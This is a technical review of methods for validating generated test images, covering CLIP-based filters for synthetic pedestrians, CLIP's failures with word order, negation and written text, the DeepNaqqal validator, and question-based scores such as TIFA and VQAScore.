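FID is still the standard score for image generators in 2026, according to Dufour and colleagues. Researchers have proposed further alternatives, including Berthet and colleagues' Monge Inception Distance (cited in *What FID Hides*, 2026), which also evaluates generative models as a whole.

Some related methods do classify individual images. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, by You, Zhang and colleagues, trained classifiers to recognise where an image came from. The classifiers separated real photographs and the outputs of several diffusion models with accuracies between 86% and 99.9%, even though the models had similar FIDs. Sets with similar FIDs can therefore differ in ways that a network easily detects. But such a classifier only identifies an image's origin, so it would flag nearly every generated test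 input, including those that kept their labels.

Precision, one of the scores that Stein and colleagues examined, is also calculated from checks on single images. The embedding of each real image is the centre of a sphere that extends to its fifth-nearest real neighbour. A generated image passes if its embedding falls inside at least one sphere, and precision is the share of generated images that pass. A clean 3 made from a 5 would normally pass because its embedding lies close to those of real 3s.

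A tester could instead require the image to fall inside the sphere of a real image with the intended label. This would reject the clean 3 if the spheres around 3s and 5s don't overlap, but it would also reject an unusual 5 outside every real 5's sphere. This makes the method a simple classifier, and the tester would have to measure its false acceptances against human labels. Stein and colleagues tested only the version without labels, and found that high precision did not consistently match human judgements even of realism.

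## A CLIP filter for generated pedestrians

FID describes a whole set of images, but a tester can check a single image with CLIP by writing its intended label as a sentence and comparing the two. In *Exploiting CLIP Self-Consistency to Automate Image Augmentation for Safety Critical Scenarios*, Gannamaneni, Klein and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to filter generated street scenes. A person then checked samples from before and after filtering, so we can estimate how many wrong images the filter accepted.

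### How the filter works

Gannamaneni and colleagues wanted test images for networks that find pedestrians in pictures from a car's camera. Dangerous scenes, such as a child running in front of a car, are hard to photograph. Their program therefore adds a pedestrian to an existing photograph from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from German cities:

1. Find a free area of road or footpath and mark a rectangle on it.
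2. Write a request that specifies the person's age, gender, skin colour, shirt colour and action (walking or running). There are seven shirt colours and two values for each of the other attributes, so there are 112 possible requests.
3. Have Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, paint the person into the rectangle. CLIP's text network turns the request into the numbers that guide the painting, and another model controls the pose.
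4. Use CLIP to classify the finished picture on each attribute. For age, CLIP compares the picture with sentences such as "a photo of a young person" and "a photo of an old person", and the better match is its answer.
5. Keep the picture only if all five answers match the request.

The filter doesn't check whether a picture contains a pedestrian, but it should still remove most pictures without one. CLIP outputs five answers even for an empty road. If those answers were unrelated to the request, all five would match it in only about 1 picture in 112.

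### Wrong pictures among the accepted ones

The program produced 1,439 pictures, and the filter kept 649. A human evaluator checked 10% of each set for a pedestrian with the requested attributes. Of the unfiltered pictures, 69.23% were correct, compared with 87.5% of the filtered ones. Applied to the full sets, these rates give the following estimates:

| Pictures | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
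| Generated | 996 | 443 | 1,439 |
| Accepted by the filter | 568 | 81 | 649 |
| Discarded by the filter | 428 | 362 | 790 |

The filter therefore accepted about 81 of the 443 wrong pictures, a false acceptance rate of 18%. It also discarded about 43% of the correct pictures, and more than half of the pictures it discarded were correct.

Gannamaneni and colleagues also compared the evaluator's judgments of 143 unfiltered pictures with the CLIP filter's results on the same pictures. The filter accepted 7 of the 44 wrong pictures (16%) and discarded 41 of the 99 correct ones (41%), so the two estimates agree well.

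Both samples are small. The 87.5% is about 56 correct pictures out of 64, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 94%, so about 40 to 150 of the 649 accepted pictures could be wrong. For the 7 wrong pictures accepted out of 44, the interval is 8% to 29%. The verdicts may also depend on the evaluator, since people can disagree about who looks young.

The filter is useful. Among the 143 pictures, 89% of those it accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those it discarded. But 11% of the accepted pictures were wrong, which is too many to certify them without further checks.

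How much a wrong picture matters depends on the test. If the network only has to find people, a picture of a pedestrian in a grey shirt instead of a brown one still has the correct label. The shirt colour matters if the tester wants to know whether the network misses people in brown. In the first kind of test, only pictures without a recognisable pedestrian would produce false failures, and the evaluation doesn't count these separately.

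Gannamaneni and colleagues didn't count failures either, because they had no correct pixel labels for the new pictures. Instead, they inspected the output of three networks that label every pixel. The strongest network outlined the new pedestrians without problems, but the other two made visible mistakes. Without a count of failures, the share of wrong pictures among them is unknown, and the selection effect could raise it well above one in eight.

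The loss of correct pictures doesn't worry the researchers much, because the program can make a new one in about eight seconds. Making more pictures replaces the lost ones, but it adds wrong ones at the same rate. Making ten times as many would leave about 810 wrong pictures among 6,490. CLIP's results for the separate attributes show that the lost pictures are not a random selection either.

### Brown shirts and grey shirts

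The next table covers all 1,439 pictures before filtering. The third column takes the pictures requested with a given value and gives the share for which CLIP's answer matched. The last column takes the pictures for which CLIP answered with that value and gives the share that had been requested with it.

| Requested value | Pictures | CLIP's answer matched | CLIP's answer was the request |
|---|---|---|---|
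| Young | 732 | 84% | 89% |
| Adult | 707 | 89% | 84% |
| Female | 717 | 90% | 90% |
| Male | 722 | 90% | 90% |
| Dark skin | 715 | 93% | 77% |
| White skin | 724 | 72% | 91% |
| Red shirt | 188 | 79% | 91% |
| Blue shirt | 197 | 80% | 75% |
| Green shirt | 231 | 85% | 92% |
| Black shirt | 201 | 59% | 56% |
| White shirt | 207 | 60% | 78% |
| Brown shirt | 195 | 5% | 69% |
| Grey shirt | 220 | 76% | 36% |
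| Walking | 734 | 94% | 80% |
| Running | 705 | 76% | 93% |

These figures compare CLIP's output with what was requested, not with what people saw in the images, so a mismatch can mean either that Stable Diffusion generated the wrong thing or that CLIP misclassified a correct image.

CLIP labelled the shirt brown in only about 10 of the 195 pictures that should have shown a brown one. At most about 10 of the 649 accepted pictures can therefore come from a request for brown, and their share falls from 13.6% before filtering to 1.5% or less. A tester who wanted to know whether a network misses people in brown would have almost no pictures to test it with. In contrast, CLIP labelled the shirt grey in about 460 pictures, although only 220 were supposed to show a grey one.

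An earlier study by members of the same group, *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* (Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2023), tested CLIP on real photographs. Two people checked its answers for 60 pedestrians cut out of Cityscapes pictures. CLIP was right about gender in 92% of cases, shirt colour in 78%, age in 65% and trouser colour in 48%. Its answers for shirt and trouser colour were strongly correlated (0.71), and the correlation reached 0.90 in pictures from a driving simulator. The researchers believe that CLIP mostly follows the dominant colour in the picture, whichever garment has it.

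### When the generator and the filter both use CLIP

CLIP's text network encodes both the request in step 3 and the comparison sentences in step 4. It may encode "red" and "shirt" but not the link between them, which is plausible because CLIP also handles word order poorly. Stable Diffusion might then generate a white shirt and red trousers, and CLIP might still match the picture to "red shirt", so the same weakness would both cause the error and prevent its detection. However, the filter apparently catches some of these errors, because Gannamaneni and colleagues show a picture with this kind of mix-up as an example of an inconsistency.

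The filter can accept many more wrong pictures when CLIP and the generator share a weakness. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures are wrong, and CLIP misses every error that comes from a shared weakness and 10% of the others. If none of the 300 errors came from a shared weakness, the filter would accept 30 wrong pictures. If 100 of them did, the filter would accept those 100 and 20 of the other 200, or 120 in total. A tester who had measured CLIP's error rate on photographs would expect only 30.

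Some evidence suggests that CLIP's weaknesses affect the generated pictures. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) replaced the CLIP text network in Stable Diffusion with versions trained to withstand attacks on the text. When the researchers attacked the captions, the original network produced unrelated pictures more often than these versions did. *A Training-free Synthetic Data Selection Method for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that most generated images, including some less realistic ones, have a high CLIP similarity to their prompts, so this similarity alone can't identify the poor ones. Its method also requires the similarity to be high after parts of each image are covered or mixed.

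The results for age also fit this explanation. CLIP's age label matched the requested age in 86% of the generated pictures, but matched people's labels in only 65% of the real ones. The gap may have other causes. For example, generated pedestrians may look more typical of their age group than real ones do.

Gannamaneni and colleagues present the double use of CLIP as an advantage. They call the method self-consistency, after a technique in which a language model answers a question several times and the most common answer is kept. They argue that the filter would provide no information if the generator and the classifier always agreed, but the two often disagree, and these disagreements can help identify bad pictures. For example, if the request is for a brown shirt but the generator paints a red one and CLIP classifies it as red, the filter removes the picture. The method needs no human labels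 or extra training, and it shows which attributes the two models handle badly.

This is a good reason to treat a disagreement as a warning, because at least one of the two models must be wrong. In the checked sample, CLIP was often the one that was wrong, since 41 of the 78 discarded pictures were correct. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models can be wrong in the same way.

The 18% already includes shared errors, because the evaluator judged pictures from this generator, but it doesn't show how many of the false acceptances those errors caused. To find out, someone could filter the same pictures with a model that wasn't used to make them and have people check the results.

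### One CLIP score or five separate checks

Gannamaneni and colleagues report that earlier filters of this kind used a single cosine similarity, either between the original and the generated image or between the generated image and its class label. A single score for the whole request would let four correct attributes compensate for a wrong one. If correct pictures score between 0.27 and 0.33 because the street scenes differ, and a wrong shirt colour lowers the score by 0.01, no threshold could separate correct pictures from wrong ones. Comparing the same picture with "red shirt" and "white shirt" avoids this problem because the street scene is the same in both comparisons.

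Mistakes add up when CLIP checks each attribute separately. If it classified each attribute correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would accept 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the correct pictures. This happens to match the checked sample, where it accepted 58 of 99. Each further attribute in the request would lower the rate.

Nobody appears to have tried a single score on these pedestrians, so the gain from separate checks is unknown. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison. It used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of ImageNet classes with gradually increasing snow, fog or changes of style. A filter based on the cosine similarity between each picture and the text "A picture of a" followed by the class name removed 90% of the pictures that no longer showed the class, but also 36% of the good ones.

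Their own filter adds three cosines. One compares the picture with a sentence that names the class and the change, such as snow. The other two compare it with the unchanged picture, once using CLIP's image embeddings and once using DINOv2's. The filter removes a picture if at least two of the four cosines are too low. It removed 88% of the bad pictures and 12% of the good ones. False rejections fell, but the false acceptance rate rose slightly, from 10% to 12%.

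These rates may make the new filter look better than it is, because people labelled only the 2,700 hardest of about 18,000 pictures. Classifiers, including one built on DINOv2, had accepted the rest. In a more direct check, people looked at 300 random pictures from the finished benchmark and found 3 that didn't show the class, which puts the share of bad pictures below about 2.6% with 95% confidence.

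Dünkel and colleagues also found that the filter with a single cosine discarded many of the hard pictures, so the classifier they tested looked more robust than it did on the pictures that people had approved. Generating more pictures doesn't correct this bias. They also avoided filters trained on ImageNet, because such filters might share the errors of the classifiers under test, which had learned from ImageNet too. DINOv2 offers similar protection against sharing the generator's errors, as it doesn't use CLIP's text network.

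### Other generators from 2025 and 2026

Several recent programs use CLIP to filter generated training images. A few wrong labels usually do less harm in training data than in a test. *Multi-Conditioned Diffusion Synthesis of Sand Boils for Low-Resource Earthen-Levee Inspection* (2026) accepted 815 of 1,020 pictures of leaking levees because their CLIP embeddings were at a suitable distance from the average real picture. This was done "without any human review", so the filter's false acceptance rate is unknown. *MIRAGE* (2026), which generates pictures of defective products, uses relative comparisons. For example, the new picture must match the description of the defect at least as well as the original picture does. The paper shows that the filter improves performance on later tasks, which is only indirect evidence that the accepted pictures are correct.

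De Silva and colleagues scored the realism of test images with the question-answering model LLaVA rather than CLIP. One of the systems they tested was a version of CLIP, so a CLIP filter could have discarded the images that this system handled badly. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) had people review its generated driving scenes. In a blind rating of 250 scenes, 91.2% received median scores of at least 4 out of 5 for both realism and physical plausibility, but neither score measures whether a scene has the right label.

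*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tests networks against written requirements, such as that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is close in front of it. It starts with pictures that meet the requirement's condition and that the network handles correctly. An image-editing model then changes something that should be irrelevant, such as the other vehicle's colour, and SEFAR reports a failure if the network breaks the requirement. Turning the vehicle green made the network fail in 39.7% of tests.

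These failures count only if the edited picture still meets the condition. SEFAR checks this without CLIP, using classifiers trained to recognise each condition and, for pictures of Mars, a model that outputs "yes" or "no" in response to a question about the image. By this measure, 93.4% of the edited pictures still met their condition on average. That figure depends on the classifiers, which were about 95% to 97% accurate on average and might do worse on edited pictures.

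The 93.4% also covers all tests, not just those the network failed. On average, 6.6% of the pictures did not pass the check, and the network failed on 16.3%. If both averages cover the same tests and the network failed on every picture that did not pass the check, about 40% of the failures would be invalid. The true share is probably lower, but the averages don't rule out 40%.

Mozumder and colleagues report no systematic human labels. They inspected samples from the case with the lowest pass rates, as low as 71.4%, and concluded that the classifiers had been too strict. In this case, the car should accelerate because its lane has a green light and no vehicle is close ahead. They argue that the edited pictures still meet this condition because the road and surrounding objects are unchanged, even where the green light wasn't clearly visible in the original picture. But if a person can't see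 that the light is green, the network's failure to accelerate is hard to count as an error.

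## What the CLIP score misses in a description

The pedestrian filter compared each picture with short sentences about one person. Testers may also need to check whole scenes, where the correct answer can depend on which object is on the left, which one is red, or whether something is missing. CLIP recognises the objects named in a description much better than it recognises these details.

### What CLIP's training rewards

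CLIP's training brings each image closer to its own caption than to the other captions in its batch, a group of image-caption pairs that the training program processes together. For image i, the penalty is

loss = −ln( exp(t·sᵢᵢ) / Σₖ exp(t·sᵢₖ) )

Here sᵢₖ is the cosine between image i and caption k, and t is a scale factor. Each caption has a similar penalty.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 pairs and t is 100. One photograph shows a cyclist to the left of a van. Its cosine is 0.30 with its own caption and 0.15 with each of the other 999, which describe unrelated things such as soup and beaches. The loss is about 0.0003, so training has almost nothing left to correct. CLIP can reach this loss by detecting "cyclist" and "van" and ignoring "to the left of". If another caption in the batch were "a van to the left of a cyclist" and also had a cosine of 0.30, the loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69,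 and training would push the two captions apart.

Such pairs are rare in captions from the web. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argue in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that CLIP can therefore do well in training while treating a caption as an unordered collection of words. To test how much word order matters, they shuffled the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. With normal captions, CLIP ranked the right picture first among 5,000 in 30.1% of cases. With every word shuffled, it still did so in 20.5%, compared with 0.02% for guessing. Shuffling therefore does some harm, but CLIP still makes about two thirds as many correct matches without any usable sentence structure.

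### Two pictures and two captions with the same words

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models can tell apart captions that use the same words in a different order. It has 400 examples written by hand, each with two photographs and two such captions. In one example, the first photograph shows plants surrounding a lightbulb, and the second shows a lightbulb surrounding plants.

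A model passes the text test if, for both pictures, it scores the right caption higher than the wrong one. It passes the image test if, for both captions, it scores the right picture higher than the wrong one. It passes the group test if it passes both of the other tests.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25% | 25% | 16.67% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.50% | 8.00% |
| People | 89.50% | 88.50% | 85.50% |

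The image test is the closest to a tester's task, because a tester keeps the text the same and judges pictures. CLIP does worse than chance on it, probably because the two captions have similar embeddings. The picture that scores higher for the first caption then usually scores higher for the second too, so the model fails the example.

CLIP passed none of the image tests in which both photographs came from the same series, with the same people and a similar background. A generated test image and its seed are often at least as similar as these pairs. But CLIP passed the text test on 81% of 26 examples with short captions, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", while people passed it on 77%. Those two captions name different objects, a watch and a gift, so recognising the object is enough to pass.

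Some of the examples test more than word order. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. These difficulties don't explain CLIP's low pass rate on the image test. CLIP passed 42 examples, and even if all 42 were among the 272 or more without these difficulties, its pass rate on those would be at most about 15%, still below chance.

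### A cyclist and a van

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a much larger test with 23,937 cases, each with one picture and two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing would be right half the time. CLIP's accuracy was 63% according to the main text, or 59% according to the detailed results. It was 62% in a similar test where the captions swapped properties, such as which of two things is open and which is crouched.

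CLIP scored 49% on both "to the left of" and "to the right of", with 7,741 cases for each. None of the other five models scored above 52% on either.

Suppose a tester wants a picture of a cyclist to the left of a van, and the generator swaps them. The network under test reports where each road user is. If it correctly places the cyclist on the right and the van on the left, the tester counts two errors because they expect the opposite.

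A simplified embedding shows why the CLIP score may not reveal the reversal. The first number represents a cyclist, the second a van and the third their arrangement, which has little weight. The description "a cyclist to the left of a van" has the embedding (1, 1, 0.1).

| Picture | Embedding | Cosine with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist to the left of a van | (1, 1, 0.1) | 1.00 |
| Cyclist to the right of a van | (1, 1, −0.1) | 0.99 |
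| Van without a cyclist | (0, 1, 0) | 0.71 |

Real cosines between images and texts are much lower. The CLIP score is 2.5 times the cosine, so if the correct picture had a cosine of 0.30 and the others fell in proportion, the scores would be about 0.75 for the correct picture, 0.74 for the reversed one and 0.53 for the one without a cyclist. A threshold of 0.65 would reject only the last. As with a wrong shirt colour, the drop from 0.75 to 0.74 is too small for a stricter threshold to help.

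Comparing the same picture with two sentences helps with shirt colours but not with left and right, where the 49% result is no better than chance. It would be safer to find the cyclist and the van with a separate object detector and compare their horizontal positions.

The information may still be present in CLIP's image network, as Li and colleagues found when LLaVA-1.5 used that network's patch embeddings. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) also places the weakness in the comparison between images and texts, which is the comparison the CLIP score uses.

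### Tests that a model could pass without the picture

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found many absurd or ungrammatical wrong captions in tests that ask a model to pick the correct caption for an image. A caption such as "the grass is eating the horse" can be rejected without seeing the image. The paper tried two models that were given only the captions. One chose the more plausible caption and the other chose the more grammatical one. These text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing tasks.

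This flaw casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones, because absurd captions should make a test easier. CLIP's poor results therefore still count against it. The captions about left and right are also usually equally plausible in either order. In Winoground, each caption is correct for one of the two pictures, so a model that always chose the more plausible caption would fail every text test.

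The flaw matters more for attempts to repair CLIP. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained NegCLIP by retraining CLIP on COCO with additional wrong captions, made by swapping words. NegCLIP scored 81% on relations, though still only 50% on left and right. Hsieh and colleagues trained a similar version, which scored 94% on the older kind of swapped captions but only 76% on their own improved ones, where people scored 99.5%. Retraining on COCO alone raised the score on the improved captions from 63% to 71%, so the wrong captions added only about 5 points.

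To make the improved captions, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible descriptions that didn't match the picture. They checked these by hand and removed any that did match. Then they selected examples so that the correct caption was the more plausible or grammatical one only about half the time, so the text-only models could do no better than guess. The final test has 7,512 examples, each with one correct and one wrong caption.

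| Change in the wrong caption | Seven original CLIP models | Best of all 17 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces an object | 91–94% | 97% | 100% |
| Replaces a property | 79–84% | 88% | 99% |
| Replaces a relation | 65–71% | 75% | 97% |
| Swaps two objects | 57–65% | 67% | 99% |
| Swaps two properties | 62–68% | 75% | 100% |
| Adds an object | 75–83% | 93% | 99% |
| Adds a property | 69–76% | 86% | 99% |

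So the models are still weak on swaps when the captions are fair. Larger models didn't reliably do better. One with 2.5 billion parameters scored 62% on swapped objects, while one less than half its size scored 67%. With only 246 examples of swapped objects, each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, but all 17 models scored far below people.

### When a named object is missing

The first row of the table is the best evidence for using the CLIP score. If a picture shows bears and the wrong caption mentions ducks, CLIP usually gives the right caption the higher score. This is consistent with how Dünkel and colleagues removed a high share of wrong-class pictures using a single CLIP cosine.

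CLIP is less reliable when the wrong caption names everything in the picture and adds one object that isn't there. The original models chose the right caption in 75–83% of these cases. This test is closer to a generator drawing the van but leaving out the cyclist, because the rest of the description still fits. The stronger models are therefore a better choice for detecting missing objects, and the best of them scored 93%. Describing each object in a separate sentence may also help, though this test doesn't measure that.

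Even these figures may be optimistic for a tester who uses a threshold, because Hsieh and colleagues compared two captions for the same picture.

### Descriptions that contain "no"

A tester who wants an empty road might describe it as "a street with no pedestrians". Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested whether CLIP can use such descriptions. CLIP had to choose the right caption for a picture from four that differed in what they described as present or absent. It scored 39% on COCO photographs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

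CLIP does much worse than its average suggests when the right caption only states that something is absent. On another collection, VOC2007, it scored 3% in these cases, compared with 82% when the right caption named objects in the picture. The 3% is far below chance because the wrong captions often deny the presence of an object that is clearly visible. For a picture of a dog, "This image does not include a dog" contains the word "dog", and CLIP tends to match that word to the picture regardless of the "not".

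Alhamoud and colleagues also compared the text embeddings of captions with and without the negation. The embeddings largely overlapped, so CLIP had already lost most of the difference before comparing a caption with an image.

An image of a street full of pedestrians could score high for "a street with no pedestrians". A better check is to score the image against "a street with pedestrians" and treat a high score as a warning that pedestrians may be present. This check relies on CLIP's ability to recognise objects, but it can still miss a small or partly hidden person.

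### Words written in the picture

CLIP also responds to written words in an image. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues wrote a word eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 7–8% of the pixels. They classified the photographs with a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features. The word "trash" changed the classification to "waste container" in 95.4% of cases, and "shark" changed it to "great white shark" in 62.2%. In one example, the word "pizza" made CLIP classify a chihuahua as a pizza with 84% confidence.

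*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested a more ordinary situation with the same cosines as the CLIP score. The researchers took 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. One of the larger original CLIP models chose correctly 99% of the time with the writing covered, but only 40% of the time with it visible.

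This test is especially hard because the word written in the image is always the other possible answer. A sign that reads "Bakery" should do less harm when the choice is between "cyclist" and "pedestrian". But street scenes contain plenty of relevant writing. If a generator painted "Bicycle Rental" on the side of a van and left out the cyclist, the writing could raise the score for "a cyclist next to a van". Westerhoff and colleagues didn't test this case, because all their photographs contain the named object.

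### High scores for distorted pictures

A visibly damaged picture can also have a high score. *DUAW* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents an almost invisible watermark that protects artists' pictures from imitation. Stable Diffusion produces badly distorted output when trained on watermarked pictures. To measure this effect, Ye and colleagues compared the generated pictures with the originals using CLIP's image embeddings, without any text.

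In one experiment with paintings, the average CLIP-based score fell only about 3%, from 0.585 to 0.566. A separate measure of unnaturalness rose from 35.6 to 51.3, and a classifier trained to recognise the distortion detected it in 99% of the pictures. Across all the main experiments, the CLIP-based score fell by between 1% and 11%. Ye and colleagues warn that the score measures similarity of meaning and largely ignores distortions.

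The CLIP score ignores some damage to a picture. This is useful for checking labels, but it also means a high score isn't evidence that the picture is realistic. Ye and colleagues didn't ask people to name what the distorted pictures showed, so we can't tell from their results how many had become invalid.

### Newer models and retrained versions

Progress since the original CLIP has been uneven. On the photographs with sticky notes, the newer SigLIP scored 81%, twice the original CLIP's score. Training data may account for much of the difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared versions of one CLIP design trained on different datasets, and their scores ranged from 68% to 92%. Across 99 models, visible writing still lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

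However, Alhamoud and colleagues found that SigLIP, AIMV2 (another recent model) and larger versions of CLIP handled negation no better than the original CLIP. Retraining CLIP on millions of captions with negations raised its score on COCO from 39% to 54%, which means it still chose the wrong caption almost half the time. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) still describes negation as an unresolved problem for models of this kind. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 models that answer questions about pictures also did much worse when the question contained a negation.

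These newer results don't cover swapped objects. The best score for those in the table is 67%, from 2023. A tester who wants to use a newer model for scenes like the cyclist and the van can test it by mirroring correct pictures and checking how often the score falls.

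## Validators trained on human labels, and models that answer questions about the image

Testers adapted CLIP to a task it was not trained for. In *DEEPNAQQAL* (2026), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues instead trained a neural network validator, DeepNaqqal, on people's verdicts about generated test inputs. DeepNaqqal learns from the images themselves, whereas HiL-TV learned from thirteen ready-made scores.

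### How DeepNaqqal learns

The training images come mainly from the human study by Riccio and Tonella, so the network under test had misclassified all of them. That study had only 80 photographs from ImageNet. Maryam and colleagues enlarged this part to 480 and recruited 96 more assessors, again dropping images on which the two assessors disagreed. Training then runs as follows:

1. Set aside 30% of the images for testing, with the same shares of valid images and of each generator as in the rest.
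2. Group the training images by generator and verdict. If a group is too small, add slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies, but only copies that the classifier under test also misclassifies.
3. Take VGG-16, a network trained to recognise ImageNet's categories, and replace its output with a choice between "valid" and "invalid".
4. Train only the new layers, using eight different divisions of the training images, and keep the best version.

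The comparison included DAIV, SelfOracle and DeepSVDD. DeepSVDD accepts an image if its embedding lies inside a sphere around the embeddings of ordinary images. The other three validators were LLaVA, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, general models that received the image and a definition of validity. They received no labelled examples, because in early trials the models copied the examples' labels regardless of what the image showed.

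The next table gives each validator's accuracy, meaning its agreement with people's verdicts. The last row is calculated from the share of valid images.

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
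| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepting every image | 96.0% | 80.9% | about 95% |

The digit figures in the last row come from the human study, in which 459 of 478 handwritten digits and 296 of 366 house numbers were valid. The ImageNet figure is an estimate. All the photographs from DLFuzz and Feature Perturbations were valid, and apparently so were nearly all of DeepXplore's. In one experiment, three very different validators each scored exactly 77.3% on SINVAD's photographs, as they would if about 77% of the photographs were valid and all three validators accepted every photograph.

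DeepNaqqal has the highest accuracy on all three collections. On the digits, it is the only validator that clearly beats accepting every image. DAIV's 94.7% on ImageNet is about what a tester would get without a validator. DeepNaqqal's lead there is also small, since one percentage point is only one or two of the roughly 130 test photographs.

### Accuracy and false acceptances

When nearly all images are valid, accuracy depends mostly on how a validator treats the valid ones. A validator that accepts all 478 handwritten digits, 19 of which are invalid, has an accuracy of 96.0% and a false acceptance rate of 100%. A second validator that rejected all 19 invalid digits, but also 46 valid ones, would have an accuracy of 90.4% and a false acceptance rate of 0%. The second validator would be better for a tester who wants a reliable failure count.

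GPT-5.1's low accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. It agreed with people on only 26.3% of DLFuzz's 99 handwritten digits. People had judged all of them valid, so every disagreement was a false rejection, probably because of the added noise. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, which include 18 invalid ones, GPT-5.1 scored 84.9%, while accepting every digit would have scored 80.6%.

Maryam and colleagues report accuracy but not false acceptance rates. The false acceptance rate would be highest if every error were a false acceptance, and it would then equal the share of errors divided by the share of invalid images. For DeepNaqqal, this maximum is about 50% on MNIST (2.0/4.0), about 74% on SVHN (14.1/19.1), and nearly 80% on ImageNet. The true rates are probably lower, since some errors are likely to be false rejections, but a validator with 98% accuracy on MNIST could still accept half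 of the invalid digits.

### Generators that the validator has not seen

A tester with a new generator has no labelled images from it. To simulate this, Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal on all generators but one and tested it on the one left out. They also trained and tested it on one generator at a time. The table compares the two experiments for generators that have results from both and produced a substantial number of invalid images. It also includes two house-number generators that produced few invalid images.

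| Images | Accepting every image | Trained on the same generator | Trained on the other generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, handwritten | 81% | 98% | 84% |
| DeepXplore, house numbers | 76% | 91% | 87% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 61% | 94% | 74% |
| Feature Perturbations, house numbers | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| SINVAD, house numbers | 91% | 92% | 83% |
| DLFuzz, house numbers | 96% | 93% | 85% |
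| SINVAD, photographs | about 77% | 86% | 77% |

DeepNaqqal clearly learned to recognise invalid images from DeepXplore and DeepJanus when it was trained on examples of them. Without those examples, it could still recognise some of the invalid digits, but on SINVAD's photographs it did no better than accepting everything. Averaged over the generators left out of training, its accuracy was 96.0% on MNIST, 81.9% on SVHN and 92.9% on ImageNet, while accepting every image would have scored about 95.9%, 80.9% and 94%. Maryam and colleagues conclude that DeepNaqqal generalises well to unseen generators, but these figures are only weak evidence for that.

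The handwritten digits were a particularly poor test of it. Eighteen of the 19 invalid digits came from DeepXplore, so when the researchers left DeepXplore out, DeepNaqqal had only one invalid digit and altered copies of it to learn from.

The same shortage affects the finding that few labels are enough. With a tenth of the training images, accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points on MNIST, 3.3 on SVHN and 2.8 on ImageNet. But a tenth of the MNIST training set is about 33 digits, of which one or two would be invalid, and the resulting accuracy is less than a percentage point higher than accepting every image would give. A tester would do better to label images from the generator in use, including plenty of invalid ones.

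### Valid images with the wrong label

DeepNaqqal predicts validity from the generated image alone, so it can't distinguish a clear 3 made from a 5, which has lost its intended label, from a clear 3 made from another 3.

Even a validator that perfectly reproduced people's validity verdicts would accept images that hadn't kept their original meaning. It would accept 459 handwritten digits and 296 house numbers, but 97 of the handwritten digits (21%) and 182 of the house numbers (61%) no longer showed a 5.

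The same steps could train a network to predict a different verdict, such as whether an image still shows its intended label, which the assessors' answers also provide. But the intended label was 5 for every digit and "pizza" for every photograph, so the network would only learn to recognise 5s and pizza. A tester would need labelled failures for each class, or a network that takes the intended label as a second input. It is also unknown how well DeepNaqqal judges the validity of images made from other classes.

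Dropping the disputed images makes the task easier too, since a validator in use would have to accept or reject such images as well.

### Questions about the description

General models can check the label if a tester asks about it. Researchers who evaluate text-to-image generators have developed two main ways to do this.

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns the description into small questions. A language model lists the elements of the description and writes two questions about each, with the expected answers. A second language model answers the questions from the description alone, and the program discards those where its answer differs from the expected one. A model that takes both images and text then answers the remaining questions from the image. The TIFA score is the share of these answers that match the expected ones.

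For "a cyclist to the left of a van", there might be six questions, two each about the cyclist, the van and their positions. If the generator put the cyclist to the right of the van, four of the six answers would still match, for a score of 0.67. A tester who needs the whole description to be true should therefore require all six to match. But the best answering model in the 2023 study agreed with people on only 84.5% of the questions. If that rate held for correct pictures and the errors were independent, only 0.845⁶, or 36%, of those pictures would pass.

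*TIFA*'s scores still correlated with human ratings much more strongly than CLIP scores did. People rated 800 generated images from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the text, and *TIFA*'s rank correlation with those ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for the CLIP score.

VQAScore, from Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, uses a single question: "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes":

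VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

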